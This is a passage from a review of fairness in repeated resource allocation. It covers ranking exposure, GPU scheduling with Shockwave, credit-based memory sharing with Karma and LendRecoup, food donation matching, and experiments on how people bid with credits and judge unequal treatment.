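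The example of Alice, who is alone for ten rounds before Bob joins, is a better argument. If each round brings one unit, full memory gives Bob everything for the next ten rounds. If d is 0.9, Alice's remembered total is only 6.5 when Bob arrives and keeps shrinking, so Bob gets everything for five rounds and the two then take turns. Alice stays five or six units ahead overall. This seems fair if Bob was simply absent, but not if someone kept him out, and the formula treats both cases the same.

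Kumar and Yeoh also point out that the decision-maker can choose how heavily to discount past allocations. In their simulation, discounting made even the undiscounted totals more equal when runs were long. But the same two recipients had an advantage in every round, so recent rounds were enough to reveal the problem. Discounting can hide a single early injustice, however, because with d = 0.99, an advantage of 50 units that goes uncorrected for 500 rounds counts as only 0.33.

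### Planning several decisions together

A planner with a reliable forecast doesn't have to learn about later effects. Torres and colleagues simulated six rounds in which 40 workers each receive one of 40 tasks. Every worker normally has one easy task, which costs them 5, while other tasks cost 20 or 30. Eight workers have no easy task in the last three rounds.

Under the greedy rule with memory, these eight workers had an average total cost of 103.9. A planner that considered all six rounds together gave them easier work in the first half and reduced the average to 87.3. Both figures are averages over ten simulations, and the planner was given each round's costs in advance. Torres and colleagues don't report how the planner affected the other 32 workers' costs, so the experiment shows that the planner helped the workers who were about to be at a disadvantage, but not that it made the overall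 result fairer.

Search engines face a similar problem when they rank items from competing sellers or authors. Users look mostly at the top of a list, so higher-ranked items get more exposure. *FARA* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three items, where A is the most relevant and C the least, but C has had too little exposure. A greedy correction puts C at the top of the next list. A planner can instead keep A first and put C second in several lists.

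In the simulations by Yang and colleagues, the chance that a user looks at an item is 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. Suppose items A, B and C have relevance 1, 0.6 and 0.4, and are normally listed in that order. Over four searches, the greedy correction puts C first once and uses the normal order three times, which gives C a total exposure of 2.50. The planned correction puts C second all four times, which gives it 2.52. Compared with always using the normal order, the greedy correction reduces relevance, weighted by exposure, by 3.9% and the planned one by 1.7%. The planned lists do better because they reduce B's exposure instead of A's. This could be unfair to B if B had also had too little exposure.

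FARA plans in two stages:

1. It calculates how much exposure each item should get over a set number of future searches. The aim is to make exposure as close as possible to proportional to relevance, while keeping the overall relevance of the lists above a minimum.
2. It builds all the lists together, filling the first place in every list, then the second place in every list, and so on. At each step, it chooses the most relevant item that still has enough planned exposure left.

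Yang and colleagues tested FARA on three public collections of search queries with simulated users who looked only at the top five results. They ran 200,000 searches on the smallest collection and 4 million on each of the others. They compared FARA with six other fair-ranking methods, although two were too slow for the larger collections. At equal levels of unfairness, FARA's lists were more relevant than those of all the other methods. A version that used the same exposure plan but filled the lists one at a time also beat the other methods, so the gain didn't depend on FARA's way of filling the lists.

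Yang and colleagues tried 20 fairness weights for each method, which makes the comparison stronger than a test at a single setting. But the simulation suited planning. In the smallest collection, each query came up about 250 times on average, with the same items available each time. Planning helps less when queries are rare or items change often.

Fair exposure may also fail to produce fair incomes. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) points out that income can depend on the context where an item appears. A restaurant that a delivery app shows first at 3 p.m. may earn less from that placement than one shown first at 7 p.m. A planner that counts only exposure would treat the two placements as equal.

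### How the set-up can decide the result

The choice of end date can change which policy scores as fairer. In another simulation, Torres and colleagues assign two courses per semester to two lecturers, the first of whom will be on leave in semesters three and four. They measure fairness by dividing the lower course total by the higher. The greedy rule splits the courses equally before the leave, so it scores 1 after two semesters, but the final totals are 2 and 6 and its score falls to 0.33. The planner gives the first lecturer all the courses before the leave, so it scores 0 after two semesters and 1 after four, when both lecturers have 4 courses. Teaching quality is also higher under the plan, at 12 instead of 10, because the first lecturer is the better teacher.

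If the simulation had stopped after two semesters, the greedy rule would have scored 1 and the planner 0. Stopping early can have a similar effect in the job-sharing test. If each participant holds the job for one long stretch, the best equal schedule looks the same after 24 steps as one participant keeping the job forever, so a participant who has to leave early has good reason to prefer constant handovers.

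Results also depend on the fairness weight. In the first ride-matching study, which used weights of up to 20, the bonus without penalties usually gave the better balance between fairness and service. In the second, high weights made this bonus worse for drivers than no correction. Testing a simple rule at only one weight can therefore make it look much better or worse than it is. The fairest comparison is to choose each method's best weight for the same level of service, then test those weights on new data.

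Even with the best weights, a simulation can't show effects that its designers left out. Kumar and colleagues worry that poor service could discourage people in some neighbourhoods from requesting rides, which would make the service there even worse. Their simulator used recorded requests, so nobody in it could give up on the service. If discouragement is common, a policy that helps neglected areas early could be worth more than the simulation suggests. The simulator also assumed that every driver worked all 24 hours. Assumed payoffs can matter just as much, as in the lending simulation where a short-sighted lender could profit from loans that damaged its customers' credit. Replaying records from real computing clusters avoids inventing the demand, but recorded users can't react to a new rule either.

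## Evidence from computing clusters, food distribution and human participants

Studies of sharing in practice use recorded demand, working systems or paid participants, but usually only one or two of these. Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023), in *Karma*, built a prototype that shares computer memory and ran it on recorded demand from a commercial database service. Zheng, Pan and colleagues, in *Shockwave*, ran a scheduler on a real cluster of 32 GPUs, but with an artificial list of jobs. Zahedi and Freeman tested a lending rule in a simulation based on records from a Google cluster.

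*Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes a platform for food donations that went live in Indiana in April 2024, but the published results come from simulations. Evidence on how people behave comes from two experiments, one with 400 paid participants online and one with 40 in a laboratory.

### How varying demand leads to unequal totals

Vuppalapati and colleagues examined 30 days of records from eight Google clusters and 14 days from Snowflake, a company that runs databases for other firms. For 40% to 70% of users, the standard deviation of demand was at least half the mean. For some users, it was 12 to 43 times the mean. Demand could change by a factor of up to 17 within minutes.

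A memoryless rule can treat such users very unequally, even if they want the same amount overall. In the paper's example, three users share six units of memory per round for five rounds, and each wants 10 units in total. One user, C, wants little until the last two rounds, when the others want memory too.

| User | Memoryless max-min rule | Total | Karma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 0, 2, 2 | 10 | 3, 3, 0, 1, 1 | 8 |
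| B | 2, 0, 3, 2, 2 | 9 | 2, 0, 3, 1, 2 | 8 |
| C | 1, 0, 0, 2, 2 | 5 | 1, 0, 0, 4, 3 | 8 |

Vuppalapati and colleagues prove that with n users, the ratio between the highest and lowest totals can be of order n. In the lending example with three owners, two borrowers ended with 4 units each and the lender with 1. With n owners and n rounds, the same pattern gives each borrower n + 1 units and the lender 1. With 100 owners, the ratio is 101 to 1, although a greedy rule with memory would have given everyone 100 units.

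### How Karma's credits work

Under Karma, each user has an equal share of the resource, and a setting α between 0 and 1 determines how much of that share they can always claim. Each round has four steps:

1. Users get what they want, up to the guaranteed part of their share. The rest of everyone's share goes into a common pool, and each user receives one credit for each unit they put in.
2. Guaranteed units that a user doesn't want also go into the pool, as donations.
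3. Users who want more take units from the pool and pay one credit for each. The next unit always goes to the borrower with the most credits.
4. Donated units go out first, starting with those of the donor who has the fewest credits. The donor earns a credit for each one that somebody borrows.

In the example, α is one half and each user starts with 6 credits. After three rounds A has 6 credits, B has 7 and C has 11, because C has lent two units and borrowed none. In the fourth round every user wants more than their guaranteed unit, and C gets all three units in the pool. In the fifth round C gets two of the three and B gets the other. Each user ends with 8 units and 8 credits.

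A newcomer starts with the average number of credits, much as Kushner and Whiting suggest for new phone users.

When α is 0, Karma is the greedy max-min rule with memory. Vuppalapati and colleagues prove that it then maximizes the lowest total after the current round, given what everyone has received so far. As the two-item example showed, this doesn't guarantee the best final totals.

The prototype kept as much of each user's data in fast memory as their allocation allowed and the rest in remote storage, which took 50 to 100 times as long to access. Vuppalapati and colleagues drew 100 users and a 15-minute period at random from the Snowflake records and reallocated memory every second. With fixed equal shares, the highest user throughput, in requests per second, was 7.8 times the lowest. The ratio was 4.3 under the memoryless rule and 1.8 under Karma.

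The paper defines performance disparity as the ratio between the median user's performance and the worst-off user's. This disparity was about 2.4 times as high under the memoryless rule as under Karma. Average performance was about the same under both rules, and both used about 95% of the memory. For the slowest 0.1% of requests, however, Karma reduced the disparity in delays by a factor of only 1.2.

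This is good evidence that remembering past allocations can make totals more equal without wasting resources, although it comes from one sample of users over a short period. The amounts of computer memory they wanted were real, but the individual requests were artificial. The main tests set α to one half, while the proofs cover only α = 0. Lower values of α made the totals more equal but guaranteed users less in each round.

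### What memory costs when users are strategic

Under a memoryless rule, a user's request today doesn't affect what they get tomorrow. Freeman and colleagues prove that, for shared computing, the memoryless max-min rule is *strategyproof*, meaning that nobody can gain by misstating their demand. It also provides *sharing incentives*, meaning that nobody does worse than they would with only their own resources. Both results assume that users get no value from units beyond their demand. Even under this assumption, the greedy rule with memory has neither property.

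In one example about sharing incentives, three owners each contribute 3 units per round. For the first nine rounds they want 1, 2 and 6 units, and each gets that amount. In the tenth round they want 9, 9 and 6. Their totals so far are 9, 18 and 54, so the greedy rule gives all nine units to the first owner. The second owner, who lent one unit in each of the first nine rounds, gets nothing back and ends with 18 units, but would have had 21 without joining the pool.

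The example for strategyproofness has three owners with one unit each. A wants 3 units in each of three rounds, B wants 3 in the first and third, and C wants 3 in the second. If A is honest, it ends with 3.375 units. If A pretends to want nothing in the first round, B gets all three units. A then has a lower total than if it had been honest when it competes with C in the second round and B in the third, and it ends with 3.75.

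Vuppalapati and colleagues show that such lies have limited benefits and can be risky. When α is 0, users can't gain by overstating their demand. Understating it can raise a user's total by at most half, and only if the user knows everyone's future demands. With n users, one who mispredicts those demands can end up with a total (n + 2)/2 times smaller, or 51 times smaller with 100 users. The prototype also included users who always claimed at least their fair share, even when they needed less. If these users had become honest, the system could have met a 17% to 60% larger share of their demand.

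The conflict is worse if surplus units still have a small value. Suppose two owners contribute one unit each, and only the first has an urgent use for them. An efficient rule gives both units to the first owner, and the second loses the small benefit of keeping their own. Freeman and colleagues prove that no efficient rule in this setting can be strategyproof or provide sharing incentives. They propose a less efficient rule that is strategyproof and guarantees everyone at least half of what they would get alone. In their simulations, everyone got at least 98% of what they would get alone.

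### Credit fairness

The owner who lent nine units and got nothing back has a complaint that max-min fairness doesn't recognise. Zahedi and Freeman define *credit fairness* to capture it. A rule is credit-fair if it is possible to keep a credit balance for each owner that satisfies these conditions:

- Everyone starts at zero, and the sum of all balances never rises.
- Owners who use less than they contribute don't lose credits and gain at most one for each unit they leave unused. Owners who use more don't gain credits and lose at most one for each extra unit.
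- If the other owners together use more than they contributed, the lender gains at least one credit for each extra unit.
- Owners can always claim as much as they contribute, minus any credits they owe.
- Nobody gets more than their contribution plus their balance while someone else who wants more gets less than theirs.

A rule that is both credit-fair and efficient also provides sharing incentives. Zahedi and Freeman's rule, LendRecoup, is both. When there aren't enough units to meet every demand, it first meets each owner's demand up to their contribution plus balance, then gives any remaining units to the owners with the lowest totals. If there are too few units for the first step, it shares them as evenly as possible within those limits.

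In the ten-round example, the balances after nine rounds are 18, 9 and −27. The first two owners can each claim all nine units in the last round, and the third can claim none, so LendRecoup gives 4.5 units to each of the first two. The final totals are 13.5, 22.5 and 54, and all three owners do better than they would alone. But the lowest total is 13.5, compared with 18 under the greedy rule, because LendRecoup aims to repay lenders rather than to help whoever has received least.

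Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule can be credit-fair, efficient and strategyproof if it is also anonymous, meaning that it treats owners alike whoever they are. The proof uses three owners with one unit each:

| Owner | Demands | Allocation if A is honest | Allocation if A reports 0 in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 0, 0, 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 1.5, 0, 0, 3 |
| B | 3, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 2, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
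| C | 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 0, 1.5, 2, 2, 0 |

If A is honest, only C lends in the first round, so C has the stronger claim in the second. If A pretends to need nothing, A becomes a lender too and shares the second round's units equally with C. The lie also leaves B with a debt, so A can claim all three units in the last round. A gives up 1 unit and gains 1.5, for a total of 4.5 instead of 4. The other three properties determine every allocation in the table, so any rule that has them rewards this lie.

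A rule can satisfy any two of credit fairness, efficiency and strategyproofness. The memoryless rule is efficient and strategyproof, and letting all owners keep their own units is credit-fair and strategyproof. LendRecoup is not fully strategyproof, but an owner can't get more in the current round by lying.

The simulation had 50 owners and 500 rounds of 15 minutes each, with demands taken from 2011 Google records. Each owner's contribution per round equalled their average demand per round.

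| Rule | Owners worse off than alone | Lowest total, relative to going alone | Worst-off owner relative to the median, per unit contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless max-min | 0% | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Greedy with memory | 35.8% | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Karma, α = ½ | 36.5% | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| LendRecoup | 0% | 1.00 | 0.26 |

All four rules produced the same total utility. Memory made the owners' totals much more equal, but more than a third of them would have been better off outside the pool. The losses were small, averaging 4% for the owner who lost the most. Such losses may be acceptable if owners have to take part, as departments of one company might, but even small losses could break up a pool that owners can leave. The simulation can't show whether owners would leave, because its owners always reported their demands honestly and stayed in the pool.

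### Planning for jobs that change speed

Zheng and colleagues study another reason a step-by-step rule can fail. Many jobs that train AI models process data in larger batches as training goes on, so they speed up. A scheduler that assumes a job will continue at its current speed therefore overestimates how much time the job still needs.

The usual fairness measure for such jobs is a job's actual finishing time divided by a fair finishing time. If N jobs compete, the fair time is N times as long as the job would take alone with all the GPUs it asked for. A ratio above 1 means the job finished later than is fair.

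Suppose three jobs compete, and one of them would take 12 hours alone at its current speed. Its fair finishing time seems to be hour 36. But the second half of the job will run twice as fast, so the job would take only 6 + 3 = 9 hours alone, and its true fair finishing time is hour 27. If the job reaches its halfway point at hour 25, it still seems to have 11 hours left for 6 hours of work. When it speeds up, it turns out to have only two hours left for three hours of work, so it will miss its fair finishing time even if the scheduler gives it priority immediately.

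In one test, a job gradually sped up by a factor of 1.7. Themis, a scheduler that gives priority to the jobs that are furthest behind, updated its estimates after every change, but the job still took about twice its fair time. A scheduler that ignored the changes made it take three times as long.

Shockwave plans ahead in three steps:

1. It predicts how long each phase of a job will last. If a job has 100 passes through the data and up to four phases, the first guess is 25 passes per phase. If the first phase lasts 40, the new guess for each of the other three is 20.
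2. It uses these predictions to estimate when each job will finish and how that compares with its fair time.
3. It chooses a schedule for the next 20 rounds of two minutes each. The schedule maximises a weighted sum of the logarithms of the jobs' progress, minus a penalty for delaying the time when all jobs are done. The weight is the fifth power of the predicted fairness ratio, so a job that seems likely to finish 20% late counts about 2.5 times as much as one that is on time.

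The scheduler makes a new plan when the 20 rounds are over, when a job arrives or finishes and, by default, when a job changes speed.

On the 32-GPU cluster, with 120 jobs, Themis and two other schedulers took on average 1.3 times as long as Shockwave to finish all the work. Their worst fairness ratios were on average about twice Shockwave's, while average job completion times were similar. Shockwave's worst ratio was still 1.82, so at least one job took 82% longer than its fair time. Zheng and colleagues found similar or larger advantages in simulations with up to 256 GPUs and about 900 jobs.

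Only part of this gain came from predicting changes in speed, since Shockwave still improved the time to finish all jobs by about 18% in simulations where no job changed speed. The gain also depended on accurate forecasts. Random errors of up to 20% in the predicted running times made the whole set of jobs take 14% longer, and errors of up to 100% made it take 36% longer, which removed the advantage over the other schedulers. Errors of up to 20% affected fairness less, raising the worst ratio by 11%.

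Zheng and colleagues also compared Shockwave with Pollux, which can change the number of GPUs a job uses. Jobs took about a third as long on average under Pollux, but the worst fairness ratio was 1.58 times as high and many more jobs finished late. The comparison can't show whether planning is better than Pollux's round-by-round approach, because Shockwave kept each job's number of GPUs fixed.

Later work has adopted parts of this approach and criticised others. *Tesserae* (2025) uses job lists modelled on Shockwave's and reports the same fairness measure. *DeepShare* (2026) objects that Themis and Shockwave don't distinguish between essential jobs and those that can wait. *OAK* (2026) argues that schedulers should account for both waiting time and the overhead of restarting a job. This overhead matters for any rule that corrects unfairness by interrupting one job to run another, and Shockwave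 already penalises frequent restarts. These criticisms concern what a scheduler should aim for, so they neither confirm nor overturn Shockwave's results.

### Matching food donations

Food Drop, a programme run by the Indy Hunger Network, finds food banks for truckloads of food that shops or warehouses have turned away. An employee used to arrange each match by hand, and a small share of the possible recipients got most of the food. On the new platform, a driver fills in a form, the software picks a food bank, and the food bank accepts or declines by phone. If five decline, a person takes over.

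The program chooses between the food bank nearest to the driver and the one nearest to the driver's destination. It picks the one whose clients have received less food per person so far. This is a greedy rule with memory. The formal description of the algorithm compares total donations instead, but the proofs use amounts per person. Comparing totals would leave people in populous areas with less food each.

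Choosing between two food banks for each donation spreads donations much more evenly than picking one at random. If 10,000 equal donations went to 20 equally large food banks at random, the best-supplied one would end up roughly 40 donations above the average of 500, ignoring constant factors. If each donation went to the less well supplied of two random food banks, the excess would be only about one, and it wouldn't grow with more donations. Mertzanidis and colleagues prove a similar result for food banks of different sizes. For donations of varying value, the proof requires each food bank's chance of being near the start or end of a trip to be at most about 11% below or 15% above its share of the people in need.

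The two-option rule never makes a driver travel more than three times as far as the shortest route that passes a food bank. Mertzanidis and colleagues prove that no rule with a stricter limit can guarantee meaningful fairness in every case. In simulations for Indiana, people served by different food banks soon had nearly equal totals, and drivers travelled only 12% further than necessary on average. The rule was also compared with others that ranged from the fairest possible to the most convenient for drivers. In some states one of these did about as well, but in others, such as California, the two-option rule offered a better compromise.

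The model assumes that trips are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and a greedy rule with memory tends to do well in such stable settings. A planner could gain more if some food banks could receive donations only at certain times of year.

Food rescue groups also must share out volunteers' help. In tests reported in *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (2025), an algorithm without a fairness requirement favoured the city centre, which had 720 volunteers living nearby. Adding a fairness requirement shifted support towards the suburbs, especially an underserved area in the northwest.

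American food banks have used another system, which lets them decide for themselves when to wait. They bid for donations with a currency called shares, the winners pay their bids, and the payments go back to all food banks at the end of each day. A food bank that can do without a donation today therefore has more to bid with later. According to *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024), this system significantly increased food banks' participation and helped donations move more freely.

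### What people do with credits

Elokda and colleagues tested a similar system, also called karma, with 400 people recruited online. They played in groups of 20 for 50 rounds. In each round, the program paired them at random and showed each person how many points a win would be worth to them. In half of the groups, a win was worth 1 or 5 points with equal probability. In the other half, it was worth 9 points with probability ¼ and 1 point otherwise.

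Everyone started with 9 credits. The higher bidder in each pair won the points and paid the bid, and the program divided all the payments among the group. Some participants could bid any whole number of credits up to their balance, while others could bid only half their credits or nothing. Participants earned more money for more points, with average earnings of $9.61.

The benchmark was a lottery, under which each pair would win 3 points per round on average. Always serving the person with more at stake would raise this to 4 points in the first version and 4.5 in the second, gains of 33% and 50%. If everyone bid optimally, karma would achieve nearly all of this gain. The actual median gains were 5.2% and 9.1%, about a sixth of what was possible, but 19 of the 20 groups did better than the lottery.

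When Elokda and colleagues ranked participants by how well they did, every tenth except the lowest did better than the corresponding tenth under a lottery. Most of those in the lowest tenth had stopped playing, and the program entered bids of zero for them. A simulated rule that gave priority to whoever had won least often equalised the number of wins but was no more efficient than the lottery. It ignored how much a win was worth, so people often had to use their turn when they had little to gain.

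The participants' main mistake was bidding too much when only 1 point was at stake. These bids were consistent with giving the next round only 60% of the weight of the current one, while bids for larger stakes were consistent with a weight of 80% to 98%. The most successful tenth of participants were far-sighted in both cases. Credits let people plan for themselves, although many did it badly. Limiting the choice of bids didn't significantly change the overall gains.

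*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) shows that optimal bidding maximises long-run Nash welfare under certain conditions. The experiment shows that real players can benefit even when their bidding is far from optimal. It measured what participants won, but not whether they thought the system was fair.

### Whether people accept being passed over

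In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge unequal treatment at different times. Forty participants each played a two-minute video game against a robot while a second robot helped the players. In one game, the helper divided its support equally. In another, it helped only one player in the first minute and then both equally. In a third, it helped both equally in the first minute and then only one. The unequal support always favoured the participant for half of the group and the opponent for the other half.

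Participants rated the fairness of the help from 1 to 5. The game with equal help scored 3.48 overall. Unequal help scored 1.60 when it came early and 1.63 when it came late, so timing made almost no difference. Claure and colleagues had expected late unfairness to be worse because it would be fresher in people's minds. When the unequal help came early, the rating fell from 2.88 at the start of the game to 1.92 halfway through. A minute of equal treatment then raised it only to 2.22, which was not a statistically significant change.

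These results suggest that returning to equal treatment isn't enough to make people forgive an earlier imbalance. The helper never made up for the lost minute, so the results don't show whether compensation would be enough. *The Fairness Fair* (2023) lists how people judge fairness in sequential allocation as an open question, and notes that their judgments may depend on how far ahead they look and how much they discount future allocations. A direct test would give the disadvantaged player extra help later in the game and tell only some participants about it in advance.
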